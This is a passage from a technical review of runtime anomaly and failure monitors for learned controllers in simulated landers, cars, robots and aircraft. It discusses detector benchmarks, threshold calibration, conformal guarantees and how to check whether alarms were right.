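A detector that returned the number of the time step would get a perfect AUROC of 1 on the older test, because every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it. Under matched-time evaluation, it would get 0.5, because each step has the same score in both runs. The scores of real detectors can also depend a little on time. For example, a spacecraft moves differently near the ground than high above it, so the detector's score can drift upwards during a normal run.

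In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector measured how quickly similar stretches of motion diverge. Its mean AUROC was 0.901 on the older test but 0.539 under matched-time evaluation. It also reached 0.812 on the older test when the runs were normal but labelled as faulty from step 166, so most of its apparent skill came from drift. PEDM's mean AUROC fell less under matched-time evaluation, from 0.935 to 0.874.

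Matching the runs by time doesn't completely isolate the fault. Once a fault changes the spacecraft's path, the two runs can be in very different states at step 300, so the comparison includes the later effects of that change. The drift also remains a problem in operation, where there is no undisturbed run to compare against, and a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms towards the end of each run.

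### Does it help to predict backwards as well?

The same team tried to resolve the ambiguity of prediction error with a monitor called *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* (ACTI). It uses one network to predict the next state from the present one and another to predict the present state from the next one. If a transition is simply hard to predict, both networks should do badly, and subtracting one result from the other should cancel the difficulty:

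$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

Here $q_f$ and $q_r$ measure how probable the transition is according to the forward and backward networks. If both logarithms are −6 for a normal landing and −1 for an easy transition, the difference is 0 in each case. A fault with logarithms of −6 and −2 stands out because its difference is −4.

The monitor then compares this difference with its normal mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same time step,

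$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},$$

and averages $z_t$ over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained controllers in each. The main comparison used the four faults they could scale reliably in every environment: noise, dropped readings, a sudden shift of all readings, and a stuck actuator. It therefore left out late readings and action-dependent changes, the two hardest faults for the lander. The table gives results for six of the detectors.

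| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate when 95% of faulty steps are caught | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER (statistics of recent windows) | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Autoencoder on single states | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |

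All four transition-based monitors beat the autoencoder on every measure. PEDM also raised alarms much sooner than it had on the lander. One reason may be that its threshold was now the 95th percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum.

The backward network proved unnecessary. A version with only the forward network, but the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC that did not differ significantly from ACTI's, and it raised the alarm 2.2 steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that comparing with normal values at each time step may already remove much of the difficulty that the backward network was meant to cancel. At medium severity, this comparison shortened the delay by 16 steps. The comparison depends on runs that follow a similar timetable, as landings do, so it would not suit a car on an open road.

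Including the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010. In an early test with one controller and no matched runs, the gain had seemed to be 0.09. A trained controller usually takes the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The gain might be larger for a controller whose actions vary more in the same state.

To check for drift, the team again labelled part of each normal run as faulty. Eight of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect these non-existent faults when the team compared early and late scores within a run.

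The hardest faults were still difficult to detect in the environments where the team could test them. ACTI's AUROC for late readings was about 0.68 on both the lander and the video game. No detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 for action-dependent changes to a swinging two-link arm.

### Averaging over time

As with SelfOracle, averaging the score over recent steps prevents false alarms from single odd transitions but delays the alarm for a real fault. At the middle level of severity, Mittag and colleagues found that averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The gain of 0.040 is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores one step at a time, so averaging may explain much of that lead. At 50 steps a second, the four extra steps would take 0.08 seconds, in which a car travelling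 at 20 metres a second covers 1.6 metres.

Averaging can't help if a fault leaves the one-step score unchanged. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes errors that persist from one image to the next. They trained monitors on readings that already contained random noise. Partway through each test run, they made the noise correlated over time without making it stronger.

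In the simplest test in the paper that introduced DEXTER, PEDM's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. Even with its scores added up over time, PEDM took 200 steps on average to raise an alarm. DEXTER, which computes many statistics over ten-step windows, reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89, and a version that added up its scores raised the alarm after 20 to 28 steps.

On severe, sudden cart-pole faults, such as a constant offset added to each action, PEDM instead outperformed DEXTER, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 against 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but a monitor that raises an alarm whenever either detector does would also raise the false alarms of both.

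### Faults that do no harm

In most of these experiments, an alarm counts as correct if it follows an injected fault, so many of the alarms counted as correct may be false when judged by whether the system was unsafe.

*OOD-RL-Bench* has the clearest cases. It created five of its nine faults, including late readings, by editing recordings of normal runs. The controller never received the altered readings, so the spacecraft flew exactly as it would have without them. A controller that received late readings might well crash the spacecraft, but these recordings can't show whether it would. Three of the four faults in the main ACTI comparison were edits of the same kind.

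Danesh and Fern applied faults while the controller was running but avoided any that made it fail soon afterwards. They reasoned that a monitor should give warning before a disaster, and that it is easy to detect a robot that has already fallen over. On the cart-pole, the average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448, so the controller still coped much of the time.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, also argue that by the time rewards fall, it may be too late to recover. Their monitor uses a *world model*, a transition model that can predict future camera images and other readings. It raises an alarm when a new image differs too much from what the model predicted from past images, and the limit adjusts to how much the model currently relies on the new image and on the past ones. They tested it on changes such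 as cars that become invisible in a traffic game. This approach makes sense when nobody knows which changes are dangerous, but it also raises false alarms on harmless ones.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in data centres, with failures labelled. They trained a world model only on successful runs and tried two scores, its prediction error and the uncertainty it assigned to its predictions. Both scores outperformed five other methods, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The world model detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about one twentieth as many trainable parameters.

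This is better evidence that monitors that predict the next state can detect real failures. However, the team judged each run by its highest smoothed score, wherever in the run it occurred. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that the alarm would have come before the robot dropped or damaged something.

### When the model barely responds to the action

To block a dangerous action, a monitor has to evaluate it before the machine carries it out. It can't measure prediction error then, because the next state hasn't happened yet. Some monitors instead score how closely the predicted transition resembles the training data. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) shows that this can fail when the transition model's predictions change too little when the action changes.

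Their main example is a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed around an obstacle. The model compresses each image into a code and predicts the next code from the current code and the steering command. The training data include many images from near the obstacle but no collisions, so the only steering commands recorded there are ones that avoided it. With so little variety in the steering, the model can learn to predict nearly the same next code for any command. If a planner proposes steering into the obstacle, the model predicts something close to the usual safe outcome, and the monitor accepts the command because the prediction resembles the training data.

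Yu and colleagues prove when this must happen. Let $d$ be the difference between the proposed command and a familiar one. Suppose that the real next code changes by at least $m d$, while the predicted code changes by at most $L d$, where $L$ is smaller than $m$. If the prediction for the familiar command is off by $\varepsilon_0$, the error for the proposed command is at least

$$(m - L)\,d - \varepsilon_0.$$

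The monitor's score depends only on the predicted code, so it changes slowly too. If the score rises by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the code, it rises by at most $K L d$. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the familiar command's score and the threshold. The monitor then accepts a command whose prediction error exceeds $E$ whenever

$$\frac{E + \varepsilon_0}{m - L} < d \le \frac{\gamma}{K L},$$

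provided that $d$ stays within the range where these limits on the codes hold.

For example, let $m = 1$, $K = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$ and $E = 0.5$. If the model responds weakly, with $L = 0.1$, the monitor accepts every command with $d$ between about 0.61 and 2, despite prediction errors above 0.5. With $L = 0.5$, the proof would require $d$ to be above 1.1 and at most 0.4, which is impossible, so it does not guarantee a missed detection, though one could still occur.

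Replacing the score doesn't fully solve the problem. For positions near the obstacle, a score based on distance to the training data stayed below the threshold on average, no matter how far the command was from the familiar one. Ensemble disagreement sometimes even fell as commands became less familiar, because all the networks had learned the same weak response. A density score reacted more strongly, but a monitor using it still accepted some dangerous commands.

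The team's remedy is a training penalty that applies when the predicted code changes too little with the command, but only in regions with plenty of training data. In tests, a controller steered at random and the monitor replaced the commands it rejected. With the penalty, the share of safe runs in 200 simulated trials rose from 60% to 80% for the distance score, from 91% to 96% for the density score and from 38% to 44% for ensemble disagreement. In 50 trials on a real robot, the success rate with the density score rose from 90% to 100%.

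These trials measured whether the vehicle stayed safe, which tests the monitor's purpose more directly than detecting injected faults does. However, the penalty only makes the model respond more to the command, and the response can still be wrong. The penalty also doesn't address unfamiliar camera images, which Yu and colleagues identify as a separate problem in their tests on the real robot.

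## How is the alarm threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

Designers usually set the threshold from the monitor's scores on safe, familiar data. With enough care, this limits how often the monitor raises false alarms on new data of the same kind. It doesn't limit missed detections, and the limit on false alarms may no longer hold when conditions change, even if the change is harmless.

### Trading one error for the other

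The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed detections. Lowering SelfOracle's gamma-fitted threshold by raising the target false alarm rate from 1% to 5% increased the share of failures caught from 56% to 77% and the false positive rate in normal driving from 0.2% to 4.6%.

Suppose these rates applied to 10,000 windows of driving, 100 of which came just before a failure. The lower threshold would catch 21 more failures and add about 436 false alarms. It would be worth using if a missed failure were more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

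This calculation requires error rates for the period that matters to the user, such as a whole drive, as well as how often failures happen. Error rates per frame can be misleading for this purpose.

### Three false alarms in 30 seconds

At 10 frames a second, a safe 30-second drive has 300 frames, so a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% per frame flags three of them on average. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

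$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

To reduce this chance to 5%, the monitor could flag only about one safe frame in 5,850.

Real frames are not independent, because each one looks much like the last. Correlation doesn't change the average of three flagged frames per drive, but it bunches them together. If the score stayed the same for ten frames at a time, the drive would have only 30 independent scores, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. Each false alarm would last at least a second. If the score never changed during a drive, one drive in 100 would have a false alarm from start to finish, and the rest would have none.

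The same rate per frame can therefore mean a brief false alarm in almost every drive or a long one in a few drives. Averaging the score over recent frames removes some brief false alarms but delays correct ones. A designer has to count separate alarms over whole drives to find out how often the monitor would interrupt safe driving.

### When failures are rare

Rare failures make most alarms false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. If a share $\pi$ of windows come before a failure, and the monitor has a true positive rate $r$ and a false positive rate $f$, its precision is

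$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

For the DAVE-2 steering network in changed conditions, SelfOracle had a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 13.4%. If one window in 100 came before a failure, 10,000 windows would produce 76 correct alarms and about 1,327 false ones, so about 5% of alarms would be correct.

In the original test, precision was as high as 33% because about 8% of the windows came before a failure. SelfOracle's windows last about three seconds, so even if only one in 100 came before a failure, the car would fail about every five minutes. If one window in 1,000 did, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

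The 13.4% false positive rate comes from simulated bad weather, and the rate in normal conditions was 4.2%. At 4.2%, if one window in 100 is a failure window, about 15% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.8%.

### A high AUROC with frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* shows how a monitor can rank steps by risk of failure very well and still give too many warnings. The team ran OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters, on five simulated tasks, with 20 trials of each, and recorded the activity of one internal layer at every step. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple linear model that estimates from this activity whether the robot is about to fail.

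A black rectangle over part of the camera image reduced successes from 57 in 100 episodes to 17. Within the failed episodes, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when the image changed slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

The team then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores in episodes with unaltered images. A warning required two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps. The monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. The warnings covered 2.63% of the steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps. By design, 5% of those steps, or about 19 per episode, score above a 95th-percentile threshold.

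Some of these warnings may have been correct, because 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images failed when no monitor intervened. The team also counted warnings in the same episodes it used to set the threshold, so the count could be higher in new episodes.

The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too optimistic. The fitting and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have partly memorised those situations. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the team shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it.

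They also changed the image's colours, and none of the 100 episodes failed, which is surprising because 43 failed with unaltered images. Without failures, the AUROC is undefined. The colour change made the input unfamiliar but did no harm, so any warning in those episodes would have been false.

### A threshold from ten safe runs

Conformal prediction addresses the problem of per-frame rates by giving each run a single score, usually the highest score at any step. A monitor with a fixed threshold raises an alarm during a run exactly when this highest score exceeds the threshold, so limiting how often that happens limits the fraction of runs with a false alarm.

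The method assumes that the scores of the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Suppose there are $n$ safe calibration runs. If no scores are tied, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$, the designer sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where

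$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The new score exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above $k$, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For example, suppose ten safe runs have these highest scores:

0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71.

For $\alpha = 0.2$, 8.8 rounds up to $k = 9$, so the threshold is 0.66. A new safe run's score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks tenth or eleventh out of eleven, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

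A designer who took the 80th percentile of the ten scores would choose the eighth, 0.58, and the probability would be 3/11, or 27%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses an uncorrected percentile like this, so it describes its error level as approximate. The difference is negligible with thousands of runs, but robot experiments often have far fewer.

Current work on robot policies commonly uses this approach. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score from each run and sets the threshold for each task at the 90th percentile of those scores. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves that the limit on false alarms applies to the whole of a new successful run.

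The false-alarm limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a much worse monitor. Ward and colleagues had seven calibration runs of their cable-handling robot and aimed for at most 15% false alarms. With seven runs, the rule above sets the threshold at the highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 12.5% on average. But there is an 8% chance ($0.7^7$) that all seven scores are low enough that the monitor flags more than 30% of safe runs. In their tests, the best monitor accepted 88% of safe runs on average, with a spread of 17 percentage points across random splits of the data.

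### The same guarantee for good and bad scores

A conformal threshold limits false alarms no matter what the score measures. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that the guarantee attaches to the calibration procedure, not the detector. Even a monitor that scored runs at random would meet the limit, but it would flag failing runs no more often than safe ones.

Monitors set to the same limit can differ widely in how many failures they miss. In Ward and colleagues' results, with a 15% target, a monitor based on their world model's uncertainty detected 95% of failing runs, while one based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error detected 46%. These figures are rough because there were only nine failing runs.

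A threshold with a guarantee can also miss more failures than one without. Römer and colleagues compared three ways of setting thresholds for the same monitor, averaged over targets from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Limits false alarms per run? | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all steps | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| A band around the average score at each step | Yes | 72% | 16% |
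| A separate percentile at each step | No | 91% | 35% |

The paper's main result comes from the third threshold, which was preferred because it gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning. This threshold controls false alarms only at each step, so they add up over a run, as in the 30-second drive.

Even the first two flagged more successful runs than the targets allowed. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, because the tests also included changed objects and positions. The team also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, although the proof requires separate ones.

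### From p-values to an alarm

A monitor can also combine evidence from several scores before it raises an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a detector for camera images. It works in four steps:

1. **Nonconformity score.** A variational autoencoder produces several slightly different copies of the image. Each copy's squared error is a *nonconformity score*, a measure of how strange the image is.
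2. **P-value.** The detector converts each score into a *p-value*, the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. With the ten scores above as calibration data, a new score of 0.60 has a p-value of 0.2.
3. **Martingale.** It combines the p-values into one number that grows when many of them are small.
4. **Cumulative sum.** It adds up the logarithm of this number over time and raises an alarm when the total is high enough.

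The third step resembles a gambler betting that the p-values will be small. For a chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, each p-value $p$ multiplies the gambler's money by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, this factor averages 1, so the gambler expects no profit or loss. The gambler's money is then called a *martingale*.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.64 multiplies the money by 0.625, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten p-values of 0.01 turn one unit into nearly ten million. Since the best $\epsilon$ is unknown in advance, the detector averages over all of them:

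$$M_t = \int_0^1 \epsilon^N \,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon,$$

where $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the p-values.

The fourth step keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - c\big).$$

Subtracting the constant $c$ from each frame's $\log M$ makes the total shrink while images look normal. In one setting, $c$ was 6 and the alarm level was 156. If $\log M$ stayed at 16, the total would grow by 10 per frame and pass the alarm level after 16 frames.

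A second version of the detector uses a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, and scores each image by its distance from that point. The detector computes one p-value per image, combines the p-values of the last few images into $M$, and raises an alarm when $\log M$ exceeds a threshold.

### Braking in the rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos first tested both versions on a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimated the distance from the camera image, and a learned controller used the estimate to brake. The training images had a rain setting of 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. The rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery. In one test run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

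In 108 runs where the rain stayed within the training range, the detector raised between zero and two false alarms, depending on its settings. In all 92 runs where the rain went beyond that range, the detector caught it. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car at 95 km/h travels about 16 to 26 metres.

These results are good but cover little driving. If each run lasted about seven seconds, as one normal run did, the 108 runs total less than 13 minutes. The team also chose the alarm level by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same runs. The low number of false alarms therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in other driving. The theory limits how often a single p-value is small on familiar data, but not how often the tuned total passes the alarm level.

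In the second test, black lines painted on the road misled a network that drove the car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms (34%) were false if an alarm is meant to predict a crash. Every run had painted lines, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have done just as well. Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause a large error, and they leave open whether a monitor can identify the inputs that do.

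### Why successive frames are weak evidence

The martingale counts each p-value as new evidence, but successive frames mostly repeat the same evidence. Suppose an ordinary but uncommon scene, such as a road sign close to the camera, has a p-value of 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, one such frame multiplies the martingale's value by 2.2. Ten nearly identical frames multiply it by 3,125, although they all show the same scene.

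Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that frames are correlated and that the martingale would keep growing if it used all of them. They therefore limit the second version to a short window, where they assume frames differ mainly by random noise. Under that assumption, the frames are exchangeable with each other, but not with calibration images from many different scenes.

The first version has a similar problem, because all its p-values at a given moment come from copies of one image. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, which made the first version's total rise. The second version reacted less.

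Correlation also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a temperature forecast calibrated during a long mild spell. The errors are all small, so the threshold is low, and errors in the next hot spell exceed it day after day. Similarly, 2,000 frames from one quiet road cover fewer than 2,000 driving situations.

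*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) measured this effect in data streams such as electricity use and traffic. The correlation between successive values was 0.88 to 0.98 and effectively lasted 11 to 62 steps, so a thousand values held roughly as much information as 16 to 91 independent ones. The paper concludes that a monitor must either restore exchangeability or use a test that remains valid for dependent data.

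Ward and colleagues point out that using one score per run restores exchangeability if the runs are exchangeable. However, an hour of driving may then provide only a few calibration scores. Other methods accept some dependence. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), earlier work proved that conformal thresholds still work for many dependent processes, but with a weaker limit. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns how much weight to give each past score, so that the threshold can follow gradual changes. Such a threshold might also adjust to a fault that develops slowly.

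### False alarms after a harmless change

Even independent calibration runs can't guarantee the false-alarm rate under different conditions. Suppose light drizzle raises every score in the ten-run example by 0.2 without affecting the controller. Five of the ten runs would then exceed the threshold of 0.66, so about half of safe runs would cause a false alarm instead of 18%.

Ward and colleagues warn that a new background colour, worn hardware or drifting sensors could invalidate their monitor's threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which also covers monitoring of robot policies, notes that its limit on false alarms requires exchangeable runs and that nobody has runs of unseen tasks at calibration time. The limit is therefore not guaranteed for unseen tasks, where an OOD monitor is most needed.

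### Can normal data guarantee detection?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims to guarantee a true positive rate using only normal data. Its detector has five variational autoencoders, each of which reconstructs the next state using the current one. The alarm threshold is the $\delta$-quantile of their pooled errors on normal transitions, for a chosen $\delta$. The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors on a new transition reach the threshold, and the paper states that this guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$.

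With 1,000 calibration errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. A single autoencoder would flag about 95% of normal transitions, because their errors are above this threshold. It would flag unfamiliar transitions at least as often only if their errors tended to be at least as large. This is plausible, but the calibration data can't confirm it, and autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs better than familiar ones.

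The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate. To reduce false alarms, it uses five autoencoders and requires all five to agree, but this also reduces detections. If each autoencoder's error exceeded the threshold 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would exceed it only 77% of the time.

The detector performed fairly well on four simulated machines with altered physics or disturbed actions. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 (on the lunar lander) to 0.71 for DEXTER. These results don't test the guarantee, because AUROC covers all thresholds. A threshold chosen using normal data can control the false alarm rate on similar data, but the detection rate still depends on what the unfamiliar transitions look like.

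### Limiting misses with examples of failure

Römer and colleagues say they would need failure data to prove a limit on missed detections. With such data, the designer can apply the conformal method in reverse, setting the threshold low enough that most failing runs exceed it.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, did this for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. They used a simulator to help tune the warnings and show that about $1/\epsilon$ examples are enough to keep the share of unsafe situations without a warning below $\epsilon$. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives $1/(N+1)$ as the lowest miss rate that its method can guarantee with $N$ unsafe runs, which is 3.8% for the 25 unsafe runs in its drone experiment.

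This limit applies only to failures like those in the calibration set. A monitor calibrated on collisions with pillars has no guarantee for collisions with glass doors. A low miss rate may also require a threshold so low that the monitor flags most safe runs.

### What it takes to limit both errors

Farid and colleagues limit both errors without examples of the new conditions, but they need stronger assumptions and define the errors differently. Their cost-based detector, which they tested on a drone and a robot arm, requires that:

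- the training environments are independent draws from one distribution, and the test environments are independent draws from one distribution, which may be different;
- the training method provides upper and lower limits, $\overline{C}$ and $\underline{C}$, on the controller's expected cost in the training distribution;
- the robot can measure the cost of each trial after it ends;
- the detector may answer "unknown".

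The limits come from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how much worse a controller can do on new environments than on its training environments. The bound depends on the number of training environments and on how far training moved the controller from a starting distribution chosen in advance. A designer can't simply add this guarantee to a controller trained another way.

After $n$ trials with an average cost $\bar{c}$, the detector allows for chance with a margin

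$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

It declares a harmful shift if $\bar{c} - \gamma > \overline{C}$. It declares that the controller is doing no worse than in training if $\bar{c} + \gamma \le \underline{C}$. Otherwise, it returns "unknown". The chance of each kind of wrong declaration is at most $\delta + \delta'$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the corresponding limit on the expected cost is wrong.

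For their robot arm, which was trained to pick up mugs, the upper limit was 0.10 with $\delta = 0.01$. A failed grasp costs 1 and a successful one costs 0. For a total error of 5%, $\delta'$ is 0.04. With ten trials, $\gamma$ is 0.40, so the detector declares a shift only if at least six grasps fail. With 100 trials, $\gamma$ is 0.13 and at least 23 must fail. Correlation between frames doesn't matter here, because each trial contributes only one cost.

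Establishing that nothing is wrong takes much longer. The lower limit can't be above 0.10, so $\gamma$ must be at most 0.10 even if every grasp succeeds. Getting $\gamma$ that low takes at least 161 trials. With fewer, the detector can only return "unknown" or report a shift.

Answering "unknown" doesn't count as an error, so a detector that always did so would satisfy both limits. In simulation, Farid and colleagues' detector made no wrong declarations at the 5% level, but it often answered "unknown" when the cost was close to that in training. Raising both limits to 40% replaced many of these answers with definite ones. For safety-critical uses, they suggest a strict limit on misses, such as 10%, and a loose one on false alarms, such as 90%.

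## How can one establish whether an alarm was right?

An alarm was right if the controller, left alone, would have failed. Once the fallback takes over, nobody sees what the controller would have done. If a self-driving car stays on the road after the takeover, the alarm may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe drive, and the recording looks the same either way. In a simulator, engineers can find the answer by letting the controller carry on, calculating which states lead to failure, or restarting the run from a saved moment. On a physical machine, they often have to estimate the answer.

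In the invented test drive of 1,000 stretches, the monitor raised 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and missed four failures. If a fallback had responded to every alarm and always kept the car safe, the engineers would have seen four crashes without an alarm and 114 alarms followed by safe driving. Those observations would be consistent with any true positive rate from 0 (if every alarm was false) to 97% (if every alarm was right). If the fallback can itself cause accidents, even a crash after an alarm doesn't show that the alarm was right.

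Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. Testing a prediction only on released defendants can give a biased result, because judges did not release them at random.

### Letting the controller carry on

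The simplest way to check whether an alarm was right is to record it without acting on it, as SelfOracle's developers did, and see whether the controller fails. In a simulator, this takes one run per alarm.

Engineers still have to decide how long after an alarm a failure can occur for the alarm to count as right. SelfOracle's windows are one such choice. A sensible minimum is the time the fallback needs to act, but there is no equally clear maximum, so it helps to report results for several limits.

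A single run can also mislead when the outcome depends on chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes simulators in which the same test can end differently each time, partly because the network's computing time and the delays between components vary. If the car crashes in six of ten repeats, the best estimate of the controller's chance of failing is about 60%. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats tests as more reliable when they end the same way in two simulators. This guards against errors specific to one simulator, but not against an unrealistic assumption that both share.

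Fixing the random seed doesn't always give two runs the same task. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, examined seven sets of simulated robot tasks and found several in which runs with the same seed could differ in their instructions, objects or scenes. A team that runs the controller once with the fallback and once without it may therefore be comparing two different tasks.

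### Labelling images by where they lead

Reachability analysis determines for many states at once whether an alarm would be right. It computes the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all states from which the controlled system enters an unsafe state within a chosen time. An alarm is right if it is raised in a state inside the tube, and false otherwise.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed such a tube for a simulated light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A network uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft is unsafe at 10 metres or more from the centreline.

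Let $\zeta_x(\tau)$ be the state that the aircraft reaches after time $\tau$ if it starts in state $x$, and let $\ell$ be the distance to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The smallest distance over the whole period $T$ is

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \ell\big(\zeta_x(\tau)\big),$$

and the tube contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$. If the aircraft drifts to 8 metres from the centreline and then returns, $V$ is 2 and its starting state is outside the tube. If it drifts to 11 metres, $V$ is −1 and the starting state is inside.

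The difficulty with a camera is that no equation gives the image for each state. Chakraborty and Bansal used a flight simulator instead:

1. They laid a grid over the aircraft's distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading, with 101 values of each. This gave about a million states.
2. At each state, the simulator drew the camera image, and the network and formula produced a steering command.
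3. The aircraft's equations of motion then gave its direction of travel from each state.
4. A standard program worked backwards from the unsafe states to find all the states that lead to them.

A small example shows why working backwards is efficient. Suppose an aircraft can be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres from the centreline, and 5 is off the runway. In one time step, the controller moves it from 4 to 5, from 3 to 4, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Position 4 is in the tube because it leads to 5, and position 3 because it leads to 4. The other positions never lead there. Working backwards needs only one image per position, whereas simulating a separate run from each position would need a new image at every step.

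The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours for the aircraft, while Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state would have taken 67.5 days. Their method also exposed a rare failure in which the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. Finding one such case by random simulation took 145 attempts on average. At night, the marking was not visible to the network, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting state. A monitor that treated darkness as unfamiliar would have raised a false alarm in that case.

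Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used tubes to label images by their consequences. Looking eight seconds ahead, they computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two kinds of weather. For each tube, they drew 20,000 random states and labelled each state's image anomalous if the state was inside the tube and safe otherwise. They then trained a detector on the resulting 240,000 images, which had been labelled without anyone inspecting them.

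The labels also show where other criteria fail. The aircraft stayed on the runway in some states where the network's estimates were poor, and left it in others where the estimates were close but small errors built up. Changing the error threshold for failure did not remove this mismatch. Disagreement among five networks was no more reliable, because the networks disagreed in some safe states near the middle of the range and agreed on wrong estimates in some unsafe ones.

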